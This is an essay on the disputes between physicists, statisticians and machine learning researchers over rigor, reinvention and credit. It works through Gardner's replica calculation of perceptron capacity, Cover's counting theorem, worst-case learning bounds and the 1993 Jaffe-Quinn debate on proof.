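# Friction Between Physics and Machine Learning Research Cultures over Rigor and Reinvention

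## What physicists, statisticians and machine learning researchers accept as a result

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs get better at a task by fitting examples. Physicists have studied such programs, above all neural networks, since the 1980s, using mathematics they first developed for magnets and other materials with many interacting parts. Statisticians and machine learning researchers have often objected that a physicist's derivation is not a proof, that another field already had the result, or that the paper ignores earlier literature. Physicists answer that machine learning researchers build systems they cannot explain. The dispute now extends to AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing harm, where people trained in physics have applied their methods to neural networks. Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what a paper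 must contain to count as a result.

The perceptron, the simplest neural network, multiplies each of d input numbers by an adjustable weight, adds the products and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. Someone who has fitted a perceptron to m labelled examples may want to know its test error, the share of new examples it will get wrong.

A physicist would begin by assuming a source for the data, for example independent Gaussian inputs labeled by a second perceptron with hidden weights. The physicist then lets the number of examples m and the input dimension d grow without limit, holds their ratio α = m/d fixed, and calculates the test error as a function of α alone. For a typical perceptron that fits every example, the error at large α falls as a constant divided by α. The physicist's paper shows this curve with simulation results lying on it.

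A statistician would leave the distribution of the data open and write a theorem. Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019), in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses*, give the standard form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, every perceptron satisfies

test error − training error ≤ R + √(log(1/δ)/m)

Here R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best perceptron can match labels chosen by coin flips. For perceptrons R is at most a constant times √(d/m), so the guarantee shrinks like 1/√α. Quadrupling the data halves the guarantee but would cut the physicist's error to a quarter. Learning theorists can get close to the physicist's rate if they also assume that some perceptron labels everything correctly.

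An applied researcher would test the perceptron and competing methods on standard datasets and report the errors in a table, with the best figure in bold. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) has such a table comparing ways of training an image-recognition network, with each figure averaged over five runs. This kind of comparison doesn't require a formula for the test error, but it does require the standard datasets to resemble the data that people care about.

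### Three standards

Physicists accept a controlled approximation that matches experiment. An approximation is controlled if its author can name the quantity that makes the error small (here the size of the network) and say what happens as that quantity grows. Calculations in the infinite limit are far easier than calculations for a finite system, and *Statistical physics of linear and bilinear inference problems* (2016) defends using that limit on the ground that small systems often behave very much like infinite ones. Physicists also accept heuristic derivations, in which the author reaches a definite answer through steps not proved valid and checks it by simulation or consistency instead. The best-known example is the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets for averaging a logarithm over random data.

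In April 2026, fourteen researchers set out a current version of this standard in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a physics-like theory of neural network training called learning mechanics. They want the theory to make quantitative predictions that simple, repeatable experiments confirm, and they want its limits stated openly. They accept interim assumptions as long as someone eventually explains them from first principles. They also think that networks suit this method unusually well, because an experimenter can record every weight and gradient during training, which no physicist can do with the atoms of a gas.

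Statisticians and learning theorists ask for a rigorous result, meaning a statement with a complete mathematical proof from stated assumptions. A reader can then use the statement without trusting the author's judgment, and if it fails in practice, one of the assumptions must have failed. However, the provable statement may be weak. Abbara and colleagues remark that the standard bounds do not seem to explain fully why deep networks work. Their own paper includes both rigorous and heuristic results. They prove that R for the perceptron with random inputs is of order 1/√α, using an upper bound from learning theory and a lower bound from one simple choice of weights. They expect the same behavior for a network with a hidden layer, but mark that extension as heuristic.

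Applied machine learning researchers expect a new method to outperform baselines, the existing methods it is compared with. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why the field relies so heavily on benchmarks. In aeronautics, tests confirm that a machine behaves within limits already known from theory. In AI, theory seldom sets such limits, so tests take its place. But benchmark questions may have leaked into the training data, and a model can score well by using an irrelevant cue, as when image classifiers recognized cows more readily on grass than on a beach. Choosing different benchmark tasks can also change how the methods rank. An applied researcher who rejects a calculation because it rests on artificial data is therefore also relying on an unproved extrapolation, from benchmark results to performance in the real world.

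### Average cases, worst cases and teachers

Average-case analysis calculates typical performance when data come from an assumed random distribution. For example, it can give the number of coin-flip labels that a perceptron can usually fit when its inputs are Gaussian. A worst-case bound is a guarantee that holds for every data distribution in a stated class. The bound above, a constant times √(d/m), is an example, and it requires no knowledge of how the inputs arise. In a teacher-student model, one network learns from labels produced by another network of known form, as the physicist's perceptron learned from a hidden perceptron.

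Learning theorists and physicists measure the capacity of a perceptron differently, and their results differ by a factor of two. Learning theorists use a worst-case measure, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points on which a class of functions can produce every possible labelling. For a perceptron with d weights, it is d. Physicists use an average-case measure, the Gardner capacity, which is the largest number of random points whose random labels the perceptron can typically fit. It is 2d, which is larger because the perceptron has to fit only a typical labelling rather than every one. In large systems, the Gardner capacity cannot exceed twice the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, and the perceptron reaches that limit.

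The Rademacher complexity, R, is even more closely related to a quantity physicists had long calculated, the ground-state energy of a perceptron. They define a perceptron's energy as the number of mistakes it makes on the training examples, and its ground-state energy as the fewest mistakes that any weights can achieve. When the labels are coin flips, the smallest achievable fraction of mistakes equals (1 − R)/2. Abbara and colleagues knew of no earlier statement of this link in 2019, although physicists had worked on such models for decades. The link lets physicists calculate a number that learning theorists usually only bound. It also explains why the bound based on R is pessimistic, since R measures how well a learner can fit labels that follow no rule, and real labels usually follow one.

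Physicists have a standard argument for preferring average-case analysis. *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks* (2019) describes the traditional bounds as extremely loose compared with practical examples, and *Statistical physics of linear and bilinear inference problems* (2016) adds that the probability of meeting the worst case falls exponentially as systems grow. The second point holds only if the data come from the assumed distribution, which learning theorists doubt. For example, someone who picks inputs to fool a network does not draw them at random. The 2016 work also states that its methods cannot provide a worst-case analysis.

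The teacher-student model is the physicists' usual compromise between random labels and real data. As *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) describes it, a teacher generates data from some ground truth and a probabilistic model, then gives them to a student. Unlike random labels, these data contain a rule to learn. Because the analyst knows the rule, they can work out the best performance any method could reach and compare real algorithms with it. The answer may not apply outside the model, however. *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019) identifies reliance on toy models of data as the largest difference between the physics approach and traditional learning theory. It calls on physicists to solve models that share their large-scale behavior with real problems, for instance by replacing independent random inputs with the outputs of a generative network.

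### Where the work appears

Physicists publish mainly in journals. An editor sends the paper to two or three referees, and the authors may revise it through several rounds over many months. Statistics journals work similarly. Machine learning researchers send most of their best work to yearly conferences, chiefly NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each with one submission deadline for everyone. The main text is limited to roughly eight to ten pages, and long derivations go into an appendix that reviewers may skip. Three or more reviewers usually score each paper, the authors get a short time to reply, and a decision follows within months of the deadline. A rejected paper normally goes to another conference and to new reviewers, who may not know what the last ones asked for. A reviewer with several papers to judge in a few weeks has little chance of checking a thirty-page derivation, whether or not it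 is a proof.

Both fields circulate preprints before peer review, mostly on arXiv, which the physicist Paul Ginsparg started in 1991. Readers often learn of a result and start citing it before a referee has seen it. The mathematician Quinn argues in *Cultural adaptation in mathematics and physics* that such customs follow from a discipline's subject matter, and that mathematicians and physicists therefore need different publication arrangements and ethical standards. Quinn also took part in the clearest general argument about what happens when mathematicians and physicists share a literature.

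### The Jaffe-Quinn debate

*Theoretical mathematics*, an article by Quinn and Arthur Jaffe, a mathematical physicist at Harvard, appeared in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in July 1993. It is about string theory and related fields, not machine learning. Physicists in those fields had run out of experiments to test their ideas and had begun to make striking, unproved statements about knots and geometry. Jaffe and Quinn argued that proof does for mathematics what experiment does for physics, in that it catches errors and the search for it leads to unexpected discoveries.

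They wanted to allow speculation as long as it was labeled. An author without a proof should write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and should put a warning word in the title so that it would appear in every citation. A major share of the credit for the final result should go to whoever proves it. Without such rules, they feared, theorists would go astray for lack of correction, other researchers would not know which claims to build on, and students would copy the glamorous work without having the training for it. They also feared that if a theorist took full credit for a theorem after only sketching a proof, the person who later proved it could claim only to have filled in details. Nobody would then take on the job, and the subject would become what they called a dead area.

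The *Bulletin* printed the replies in 1994. In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, the geometer Atiyah accepted the distinction between proof and heuristic argument but found the tone too authoritarian. He thought new subjects need a buccaneering phase, and he listed results that physicists had argued for and mathematicians had since proved by other means. The algebraist Mac Lane took the opposite view, that nothing is mathematics until someone proves it. The physicist Friedan asked whether there was any evidence that mathematics was suffering.

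Schwarz, a mathematical physicist, made the most practical objection, that a single label is too coarse. In 1987 he had guessed that the Jones polynomial, a knot invariant, could be derived from quantum field theory, and a year later Edward Witten gave a detailed heuristic argument for it. Under the proposed rules, both contributions would be "conjectures". Schwarz suggested a scale instead, from a "pretheorem", which lacks only technical details, to a conjecture based on analogy and examples.

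William Thurston, whose work on three-dimensional spaces was one of the article's cautionary tales, questioned its premise. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, he measured progress by how well people understand mathematics, and thought that giving credit only for theorems held it back. His evidence came from his early career in foliations, where he proved the major theorems and published the most important ones. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject. He blamed papers that outsiders could not understand and a reward system that left others too little credit to earn. A field can evidently lose its researchers even when the proofs exist, which counts against the idea that labelling alone would prevent dead areas. It supports the other half of the article's diagnosis, that researchers go where they can still earn credit.

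Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, observed that few of their critics had been hurt by an unreliable literature. Leading mathematicians can judge a shaky claim themselves or call someone who can, while people far from the main centers have only the published text. Jaffe and Quinn pointed to Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts had believed because of its main ideas, although its details were still unsettled in December 1993. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired a gap in the proof the following year, so the experts were right about the theorem, but the details were more than a formality, as Jaffe and Quinn had maintained.

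They also said that their rules were not meant for physicists doing physics, only for those who want their work accepted as mathematics. Unlike the string theorists, physicists who write about learning can test their work by experiment, since anyone can train a network and compare it with the formula. That weakens but does not remove the case for proof as the only check, because a simulation tests only the settings that somebody ran, while a proof covers every case within its assumptions. Glimm, an applied mathematician, advised that work between two disciplines should meet the standards of both, which few papers on learning could do.

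### "Math-like" and "physics-like" theory

Three decades later, the same division exists within machine learning. Ren, whose doctorate is in computer science, divides deep learning theory into a "math-like" kind that seeks provable guarantees and a "physics-like" kind that seeks approximate models of observed behavior. The math-like kind includes convergence proofs and bounds on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension. The physics-like kind includes studies of loss landscapes (how a network's error varies with its weights) and attempts to find circuits inside language models, many of them by people with no background in physics.

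Ren thinks both kinds are necessary but sides with the physics-like kind because of the pace of change. The example is the algorithms that adjust language models after their main training. Trust Region Policy Optimization, an older reinforcement learning method, came with strong guarantees. Its descendants for language models kept fewer of them, and in 2024 and 2025 researchers published more than a dozen variants that work well in practice but break the original assumptions. By the time someone proves a result about one of these variants, people may have already replaced it. A mathematician could reply that unchecked intuition is also most likely to mislead when methods change this quickly, and the variants' success does not show that the intuitions behind them are correct.

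### Four complaints

Critics of physics papers on learning often make several objections at once. Any one of them can apply to a paper without the others, and settling each takes different evidence.

A result whose derivation has unproved steps may be right or wrong. In 1954 Andrei Kolmogorov announced, with only an outline of a proof, that certain regular motions survive a small disturbance, and Vladimir Arnold and Jürgen Moser had supplied complete proofs by 1962. Jaffe and Quinn compare this case with a 1973 announcement on phase transitions by two respected mathematicians, who later retracted it. Only a proof or a counterexample settles whether such a result is right, though good agreement with simulation should raise a reader's confidence in it.

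Saying that a result was already known amounts to a claim of reinvention, which means publishing as new a result or method that another field already had, usually under another name. Testing that claim requires comparing the two statements and checking that their assumptions match. For example, the ground-state energy and the Rademacher complexity are the same quantity on different scales, but a heuristic calculation of its exact value is a different result from a proved upper bound on it.

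A citation gap is the failure of papers in one field to cite relevant earlier work in another. A paper with such a gap may still be entirely original. Witten did not know of Schwarz's 1987 conjecture when he wrote his paper, and Schwarz called that conjecture negligible compared with what Witten had done. Reading habits may contribute to these gaps. Jaffe and Quinn wrote that physicists are less likely than mathematicians to search the literature, and that physics papers stop being cited much sooner. Mandelbrot, the mathematician known for fractals, accused mathematicians of giving physicists too little credit by writing that "physicists believe" something without saying which physicists.

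Whether the charge that work is useless holds depends on uptake, meaning use by people outside the group that produced it, as seen in citations, tools, hiring, funding or practice. Rigor does not settle this charge either way. Nguyen credits theories of infinitely wide networks, an idealization that no real network meets, with predicting how the best learning rate changes as models grow. Mandelbrot reported that physicists had worked out many properties of percolation, the random spread of connections through a material, and that the mathematicians who later supplied proofs had added little that his physicist friends found valuable.

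## 1982 to 1996: The replica calculation meets learning theory

Physicists began studying learning machines through a model of memory. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network of N neurons, each with two possible states, +1 and −1. Each neuron repeatedly adds up the states of the others, multiplied by adjustable weights, and takes the sign of the total as its new state. The network has stored a pattern of states if it stays in that pattern once it reaches it. Hopfield set the weights with the Hebb rule, a rule from neuroscience that strengthens the link between two neurons for every pattern in which their states agree. He estimated that such a network could store about 0.14N random patterns (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023, *Neural networks*).

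Hopfield's network lowers an energy that has the same form as the energy of a spin glass, a magnetic material whose atoms push one another in conflicting directions. Physicists had developed the replica method for spin glasses in the 1970s. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky soon used it to work out how Hopfield's network behaves at different noise levels and memory loads.

Elizabeth Gardner, a British physicist who worked on spin glasses, asked how many patterns the network could store with the best possible weights, not just those given by the Hebb rule. Earlier calculations had treated the neurons as the variables. Gardner held the patterns fixed and treated the weights as the variables, a reversal that *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) puts at the center of her theory. Gardner (1987) first gave the capacity in a short letter, and a full account followed in 1988,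 the year she died at thirty.

Whether a neuron keeps its correct state in every pattern depends only on the weights leading into it, so Gardner could study each neuron separately. A single neuron with its incoming weights is a perceptron, which reduced her question to how many random patterns, with random labels, a perceptron with N weights can fit.

### Gardner's calculation

Let p be the number of patterns, N the number of weights, and α = p/N. A weight vector w fits a pattern x with label y = ±1 if y(w·x) is positive. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which patterns w fits, so Gardner considered only vectors of length √N, which form a sphere in N dimensions. Each pattern rules out half of this sphere. Let V be the fraction of the sphere that fits all p patterns. Below capacity, V shrinks exponentially as N grows. *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron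 storage capacity* (2025) defines the capacity as the value of α at which V begins to shrink faster than exponentially.

Averaging V over random patterns is easy but does not reveal a capacity. A random label is as likely to exclude a given weight vector as to keep it, so the average is exactly 2⁻ᵖ, which never reaches zero. A few sets of patterns leave an unusually large volume and dominate the average. *Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist*, a 2021 tutorial by Bordelon, Shan and colleagues, illustrates this with coins. If n coins are tossed and Y is 2 raised to the number of heads, the mean of Y is 1.5ⁿ, but its typical value is only about 1.41ⁿ. With 100 coins, the mean is about 360 times the typical value. The logarithm of Y is proportional to the number of heads, which stays close to its average, so averaging the logarithm gives the typical value.

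Gardner therefore averaged ln V. In the first unproved step, physicists assumed that (ln V)/N is almost the same for nearly every set of patterns once N is large. This was reasonable, but nobody had proved it for this problem.

The average of a logarithm is hard to calculate directly, whereas averages of powers are often manageable. The replica method connects the two through the identity

E ln V = lim (E Vⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0

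where E is the average over patterns. It holds because Vⁿ is close to 1 + n ln V when n is small. A mathematician would object even here. Once p exceeds N, there is a small chance that no weight vector fits, in which case V is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. That possibility alone makes the average minus infinity at any finite N, so a proof must cut the logarithm off at some large negative value. Physicists ignored this complication.

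For whole n, Vⁿ is the probability that n weight vectors, picked independently from the sphere, all fit every pattern. These n vectors are the replicas. If the inputs are Gaussian, the probability that all the replicas fit one random pattern depends only on the angles between them. Physicists describe each angle by an overlap, q_ab = (w_a·w_b)/N, which is 1 for identical vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two replicas with overlap q both fit a random pattern with probability 1/4 + arcsin(q)/2π, which rises from 1/4 when they are perpendicular to 1/2 when they are identical. For p independent patterns, this probability is raised to the power p. These steps are exact, and they turn a problem with N weights and p patterns into one with n(n − 1)/2 overlaps. Gardner's inputs were ±1 instead of Gaussian, but Lucibello and Malatesta (2025) point out in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural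 Networks* that the difference disappears when N is large.

The next step adds up the contributions from all possible overlaps. Perpendicular copies are by far the most common, but similar copies are more likely to all fit the patterns. Both effects are exponential in N, so when N is large, one set of overlaps dominates and the sum can be replaced by its largest term. This is the saddle-point method, and for a fixed whole n it is ordinary mathematics. However, the identity requires n to go to zero at fixed N before N grows, and Gardner took the limits in the opposite order. No one had justified the exchange, and Bordelon and colleagues attach a "Bad Math Warning" to it.

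She also had to extend a formula derived for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on to fractions close to zero. A function's values at whole numbers don't determine its values in between. For example, adding sin(πn) to E Vⁿ leaves it unchanged at every whole number but changes the limit in the identity by π. At finite N, such additions are ruled out because V lies between 0 and 1. Physicists extend the formula for infinite N, where that argument no longer applies.

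To make the extension, Gardner needed an expression in which n appears as an ordinary number instead of as the size of a table of overlaps. She assumed that all copies are equivalent, so that every pair has the same overlap q, an assumption physicists call replica symmetry. The algebra does not guarantee that the dominant set of overlaps is symmetric, though the assumption seems natural because the copies are only a device of the calculation. Oddly, the number of overlaps, n(n − 1)/2, is negative for n between 0 and 1, and physicists then find the saddle point by minimizing over q instead of maximizing.

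With these steps, (ln V)/N tends to the minimum over q of

½ ln(1 − q) + q/[2(1 − q)] + α E ln H(t√(q/(1 − q)))

Here t is a standard Gaussian variable, E now averages over t, and H(x) is the probability that another such variable exceeds x. Setting q = 0 gives −α ln 2, the value that comes from averaging V itself. The true minimum is lower, as the coin example suggests.

As α increases, the region of solutions shrinks and two random solutions become more alike, so q rises toward 1. Near q = 1 the expression is approximately (1 − α/2)/[2(1 − q)]. For α below 2 this grows without limit as q approaches 1, so the minimum lies at some smaller q. At α = 2 the minimum reaches q = 1 and ln V falls to minus infinity. The perceptron can therefore store 2N random patterns.

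### How far to trust the symmetry assumption

By January 1989 physicists had a second derivation, which used no replicas. In *The space of interactions in neural networks*, a tribute to Gardner, Mézard (1989) used the cavity method. He added one pattern and then one weight to a large system and required the system's average properties to stay the same. This gave the same equations and also showed what replica symmetry means physically. Under replica symmetry, the weights vary almost independently of one another across the solutions, and so do the margins by which the solutions fit different patterns.

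The agreement is good evidence that letting n go to zero introduced no error, since Mézard did not need that step. It is much weaker evidence for the symmetry assumption, because he assumed the same thing in another form. He mentioned a consistency check but did not include it in the article.

Geometry gives a reason to trust the assumption for Gardner's perceptron. Each pattern restricts the weights to half of the sphere, and the overlap of many half-spheres is a single convex region. This argument fails if every weight must be either +1 or −1, because the allowed weight vectors are then isolated points, and moving from one solution to another may require passing through vectors that do not fit the patterns.

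For these ±1 weights, the method that gives 2N for the sphere yields a capacity of 4N/π, or about 1.27N. Lucibello and Malatesta explain that this is impossible because N such weights hold only N bits, too few to reproduce 1.27N random labels. The error shows up in the calculation as a negative logarithm of the number of solutions, which cannot occur if there is at least one solution. In 1989 Werner Krauth and Mézard proposed that the capacity is the point where this logarithm reaches zero, about 0.833N, and mathematicians proved this value in 2024. The replica method could evidently produce a wrong number through steps that looked the same as those behind a right one, so physicists had to know which checks to apply.

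### Cover's count and what the physicists added

Gardner's result for her original problem could be checked against a rigorous one. Thomas Cover, an electrical engineer, had published a proof of the perceptron's capacity in 1965. He counted C(p, N), the number of the 2ᵖ possible labelings of p points in N dimensions that some perceptron can reproduce. His only condition was that the points be in general position, meaning that no N or fewer of them are linearly dependent.

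He added the points one at a time. Suppose a perceptron reproduces some labeling of the first p points. The boundary between its +1 and −1 regions is a flat surface through the origin. If that surface can be moved to pass through the new point without changing any earlier label, a slight tilt either way gives the new point either label. Otherwise only one label is possible. The first kind of labeling is equivalent to a problem in one dimension fewer, so

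C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

The solution is C(p, N) = 2 × [B(p − 1, 0) + B(p − 1, 1) + … + B(p − 1, N − 1)], where B(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For p up to N, this equals 2ᵖ, so a perceptron can reproduce every labeling, which is why its Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension is N. At p = 2N, C(p, N) is exactly half of 2ᵖ. With N = 100, a perceptron can fit 160 points with random labels more than 99.9% of the time, 200 points half of the time and 240 points about 0.5% of the time. The transition sharpens as N grows and becomes a jump at 2N in the limit.

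Cover's result is stronger than Gardner's in most of the ways that matter to a mathematician. It is rigorous, holds at every N, and does not require Gaussian inputs. The number 2N was not new in 1988, and some physicists credited Cover. *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron*, a physics letter, names him first and Gardner second. Mézard's tribute credits the 2N result to Gardner and does not cite Cover.

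*Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* also shows how Cover's older theorem could reveal mistakes. Gardner had found in 1987 that capacity rises when patterns share a bias toward +1s or toward −1s. The letter deals with a harder case, in which similar patterns may have different labels, and finds that capacity can fall below 2N. Its calculation keeps capacity above N, whereas previous calculations had put it below N in some cases, which Cover's theorem rules out for points in general position.

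The physics method added answers to questions that Cover's count cannot address. Gardner could require each pattern to be fitted with a margin, so that y(w·x)/√N exceeds some positive number κ. In Hopfield's network a larger margin helps the network recover a memory from a damaged version. The capacity is then

α(κ) = 1 / E[(z + κ)²; z > −κ]

where z is a standard Gaussian variable and the average counts only values of z above −κ. *Negative spherical perceptron* (2013) reviews this formula and its later proofs. At κ = 0 it gives 2, and at κ = 1 it gives about 0.52, so demanding that margin costs nearly three-quarters of the capacity. Gardner and Bernard Derrida also calculated the fewest errors a perceptron must make when there are too many patterns. The same approach gives the typical similarity between two solutions and handles other restrictions on the weights. A count of labelings contains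 none of this information.

Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved Gardner's formula for the volume in *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem* (2001), more than a decade after she derived it. Until then, anyone who accepted the volume or the margin formula did so because the method had reproduced 2N and agreed with simulations.

### Guarantees for any distribution

Storing random labels tests memory, but learning theorists were more interested in prediction, and they wanted worst-case bounds. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, working in Moscow, published the central theorem in 1971. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made the subject part of computer science by defining what is now called probably approximately correct learning. Under this definition, a learner succeeds if, for every distribution of inputs, it has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of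 examples and the computing time may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, 1/ε and 1/δ.

In the simplest case, the learner chooses from a finite number K of functions, one of which is right. A function with error above ε agrees with m random examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, so the chance that at least one such function does so is less than K(1 − ε)ᵐ. Setting this bound equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits the examples has error at most ln(K/δ)/m, whatever the distribution of the examples.

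A perceptron with real-valued weights offers infinitely many functions, so this bound is useless for it. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's solution was to count the different labelings that the functions can produce on a sample of 2m points, the training examples together with an imaginary second sample of the same size. For the perceptron this number is C(2m, N), Cover's count. A standard version of the resulting bound is

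error ≤ (2/m) [log₂ C(2m, N) + log₂(2/δ)]

Apart from a logarithmic factor, the right-hand side falls as d/m, where d is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, here equal to N. If no available function is exactly right, the excess error over the best one falls only as √(d/m) in the worst case. Learning theorists had also proved that these rates are essentially the best possible without assumptions about the distribution, since for any class of functions some distribution makes learning about that slow.

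### Typical learning curves

Physicists turned from memory to prediction by replacing Gardner's random labels with labels from a teacher perceptron. Sebastian Seung, Haim Sompolinsky and Naftali Tishby presented *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* (1991) at the learning theorists' annual conference. The following year they published a much longer account, *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, in a physics journal. They studied the average error on new examples as a function of the number of training examples. In their analysis, the student is usually drawn at random from all the weight vectors that fit the data.

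They used the replica method for their most accurate results and compared it with a simpler calculation, the annealed approximation, which averages the volume instead of its logarithm. The simpler calculation shows where the learning curve comes from. The fraction of weight vectors with error close to a small ε is proportional to εᴺ, because the weight vectors have N dimensions. Each agrees with all m examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, or about e^(−εm). The product is largest at ε = N/m, so the typical error is approximately 1/α, where α = m/N is now the number of examples per weight. The replica calculation gives 0.625/α.

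The simple approximation thus gets the shape right but overestimates the error by 60%. Seung and colleagues found that it worked well when the student could reproduce the teacher's rule exactly, but generally failed otherwise. For problems where the student could not reproduce the rule, they also found spin-glass phases with many separate solutions, where even the replica calculation becomes difficult.

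The two theories can be compared directly for the perceptron. The guarantee below omits the δ term, which is negligible when N is large.

| Examples per weight | Worst-case guarantee on error | Typical error, 0.625/α |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none (above 100%) | 6.3% |
| 30 | 49% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 18% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.06% |

A learner needs about 30 examples per weight before the guaranteed accuracy is better than guessing, and by then the typical student is right 98% of the time. Both error curves fall roughly as 1/α, though, so for this perceptron they differ by a constant factor and a logarithm. The guarantee also covers a harder case, the least favorable distribution and the worst weight vector that fits the examples, while the typical figure is for a random weight vector and inputs with no preferred direction.

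According to the replica calculation, the error of a ±1 perceptron learning from a ±1 teacher falls slowly until α reaches 1.245, then drops suddenly to zero because the teacher is the only weight vector that still fits the examples. No curve of the form d/m or √(d/m) has such a jump. The jump does not contradict the worst-case theorem, which only sets an upper bound on the error, but nobody could have predicted it from that theorem.

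### A bridge between the two theories

Several learning theorists took these calculations seriously enough to look for a common framework. In *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*, Haussler, Kearns and Schapire set out to combine the statistical physics and Vapnik-Chervonenkis accounts of learning curves. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, joined by the physicist Manfred Opper, then proved upper and lower bounds on average-case learning curves for the physicists' random student and for the best possible Bayesian student. They expressed the bounds in terms of how much information each new label conveys.

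The closest collaboration was between the learning theorists David Haussler and Michael Kearns and, from the physics side, Seung and Tishby. They presented *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* in 1994, and a journal version appeared in *Machine Learning* in 1996. The paper starts from the basic argument for K functions, which gives a looser bound than necessary because it treats every function with error above ε as if its error were exactly ε. A function that is wrong half of the time will almost certainly make a mistake within a few examples, and there may be far more such functions than nearly correct ones.

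Haussler and colleagues therefore sorted the functions into shells by their true error. If a shell with error ε contains about e^(N s(ε)) functions, the average number that survive m = αN examples is

exp{N [s(ε) + α ln(1 − ε)]}

The first term is an entropy, which measures how many functions there are, and the second is an energy, the penalty for being wrong. At any error where the penalty outweighs the entropy, the average number of functions that fit all the examples goes to zero as N grows. Let ε* be the largest error at which the two balance. The theorem is that, with probability approaching 1, every function that fits all the examples has error at most ε* plus an arbitrarily small amount.

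This argument turns the annealed approximation into a proof. An average count can be a poor estimate of the typical count, as it was for Gardner's volume, but the chance that anything survives can never exceed the average number of survivors. Haussler and colleagues could therefore use the physicists' easier calculation without replicas.

For the ±1 perceptron, the number of weight vectors that differ from the teacher in j places is B(N, j), and their error follows from the angle between each vector and the teacher. The entropy curve has a single hump as a function of error. The energy curve rises as α increases until, at α = 1.448, it lies entirely above the entropy curve and ε* jumps to zero. Any method that fits 1.448N examples has therefore found the teacher, with probability approaching 1. Gardner and Derrida already knew this critical value, and others had extended it to inputs of 0s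 and 1s. The new theorem bounds the entire learning curve, including the sudden drop.

For a perceptron with N weights, the worst-case theory guarantees perfect learning only after about N^(3/2) examples, because its error bound after m examples falls as N/m and the smallest possible nonzero error is about 1/√N. With 10,000 weights, the replica estimate is 12,450 examples, the proved bound is 14,480, and the worst-case figure is on the order of a million. Exhaustive computer searches for N up to 32 agreed with the replica estimate.

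A second example involves rules of the form "all of these features are present", with N yes-or-no features that are each present half of the time. If the true answer is always yes, each example eliminates about half of the features that could still be in the rule. About log₂ N examples are then enough, or 10 for a thousand features, whereas the older bounds require on the order of N. If the true answer is always no, the same theorem gives only a gradual decline in error, proportional to (log α)/α. The candidate rules and the inputs are identical in the two cases, so the shape of a learning curve can depend on the rule being learned.

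Haussler and colleagues also considered targets that no available function matches. For one such version of the ±1 perceptron, they found that their bound drops suddenly only if the best achievable error is below about 1.2%. Above that level, the bound declines smoothly. A physicist who used the idealized model to predict a jump in real data could therefore be wrong even if the mismatch was small.

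They accepted several limitations to obtain these proofs. Calculating the entropy requires knowing the distribution of the inputs, and often something about the target, so they called the theory descriptive rather than prescriptive. The main theorem applies only to finite classes of functions, which excludes the real-valued perceptron that Gardner had solved. They suggested approximating an infinite class by a series of finite ones but described their treatment of that case as open-ended. Their bounds are upper limits and miss the exact constants, as the gap between 1.448 and 1.245 shows. They also proved that the entropy alone does not allow much better bounds in general.

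### Objections on both sides

Haussler and colleagues reported that learning theorists often asked whether the physics approach could be made rigorous and whether it gave any results that the Vapnik-Chervonenkis theory could not. They answered yes to both, but only for finite classes and without the replica method. They wrote that the replica method gives exact results when used correctly, but depends on an exchange of limits that no one had justified. The qualification "when used correctly" is a large concession to the critics, because in the ±1 capacity calculation the correct use had become clear only after a wrong answer.

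The objection to the assumed distribution lasted longer. The features example suggests that a curve calculated for Gaussian inputs and a perceptron teacher may look quite different from the curve for real data. Proving every step of Gardner's calculation would not answer this objection.

Learning theorists could also object to the physicists' assumption of infinite size. For the perceptron, Cover's count supports the physicists' usual defense of this limit, since the transition is already fairly sharp at N = 100. Other results are more sensitive to the limit. Haussler and colleagues warned that the late part of a learning curve may look different when N is fixed and only the number of examples grows. The physicists' results also mostly concern whether the data determine the answer, while Valiant's definition requires that a computer be able to find it in reasonable time. This second requirement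 can be much harder to meet for ±1 weights, where the solutions are isolated points.

Physicists replied that the worst-case bounds did not describe measured learning curves. Haussler and colleagues cited experiments on handwritten digits and letters in which networks generalized well with considerably fewer examples than weights. The bounds are vacuous in such cases, assuming that the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension is roughly the number of weights. Other researchers had fitted experimental curves with exponentials, which fall faster than any power law in the number of examples. Physicists' calculations from this period also produced stranger curves, including some with error peaks that machine learning researchers encountered again decades later.

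To explain the experiments, Vapnik conjectured that backpropagation, the usual training method, reaches only a limited part of the functions a network could represent, so that its effective dimension is much smaller than the number of weights. Learning theorists had also tried replacing the dimension with quantities that depend on the distribution. Haussler and colleagues thought these changes did not go far enough, because they alter the constants in d/m and √(d/m) but not the shape of the curve. Vapnik's conjecture explains how a large network could learn from few examples, but it cannot account for a sudden drop in the curve.

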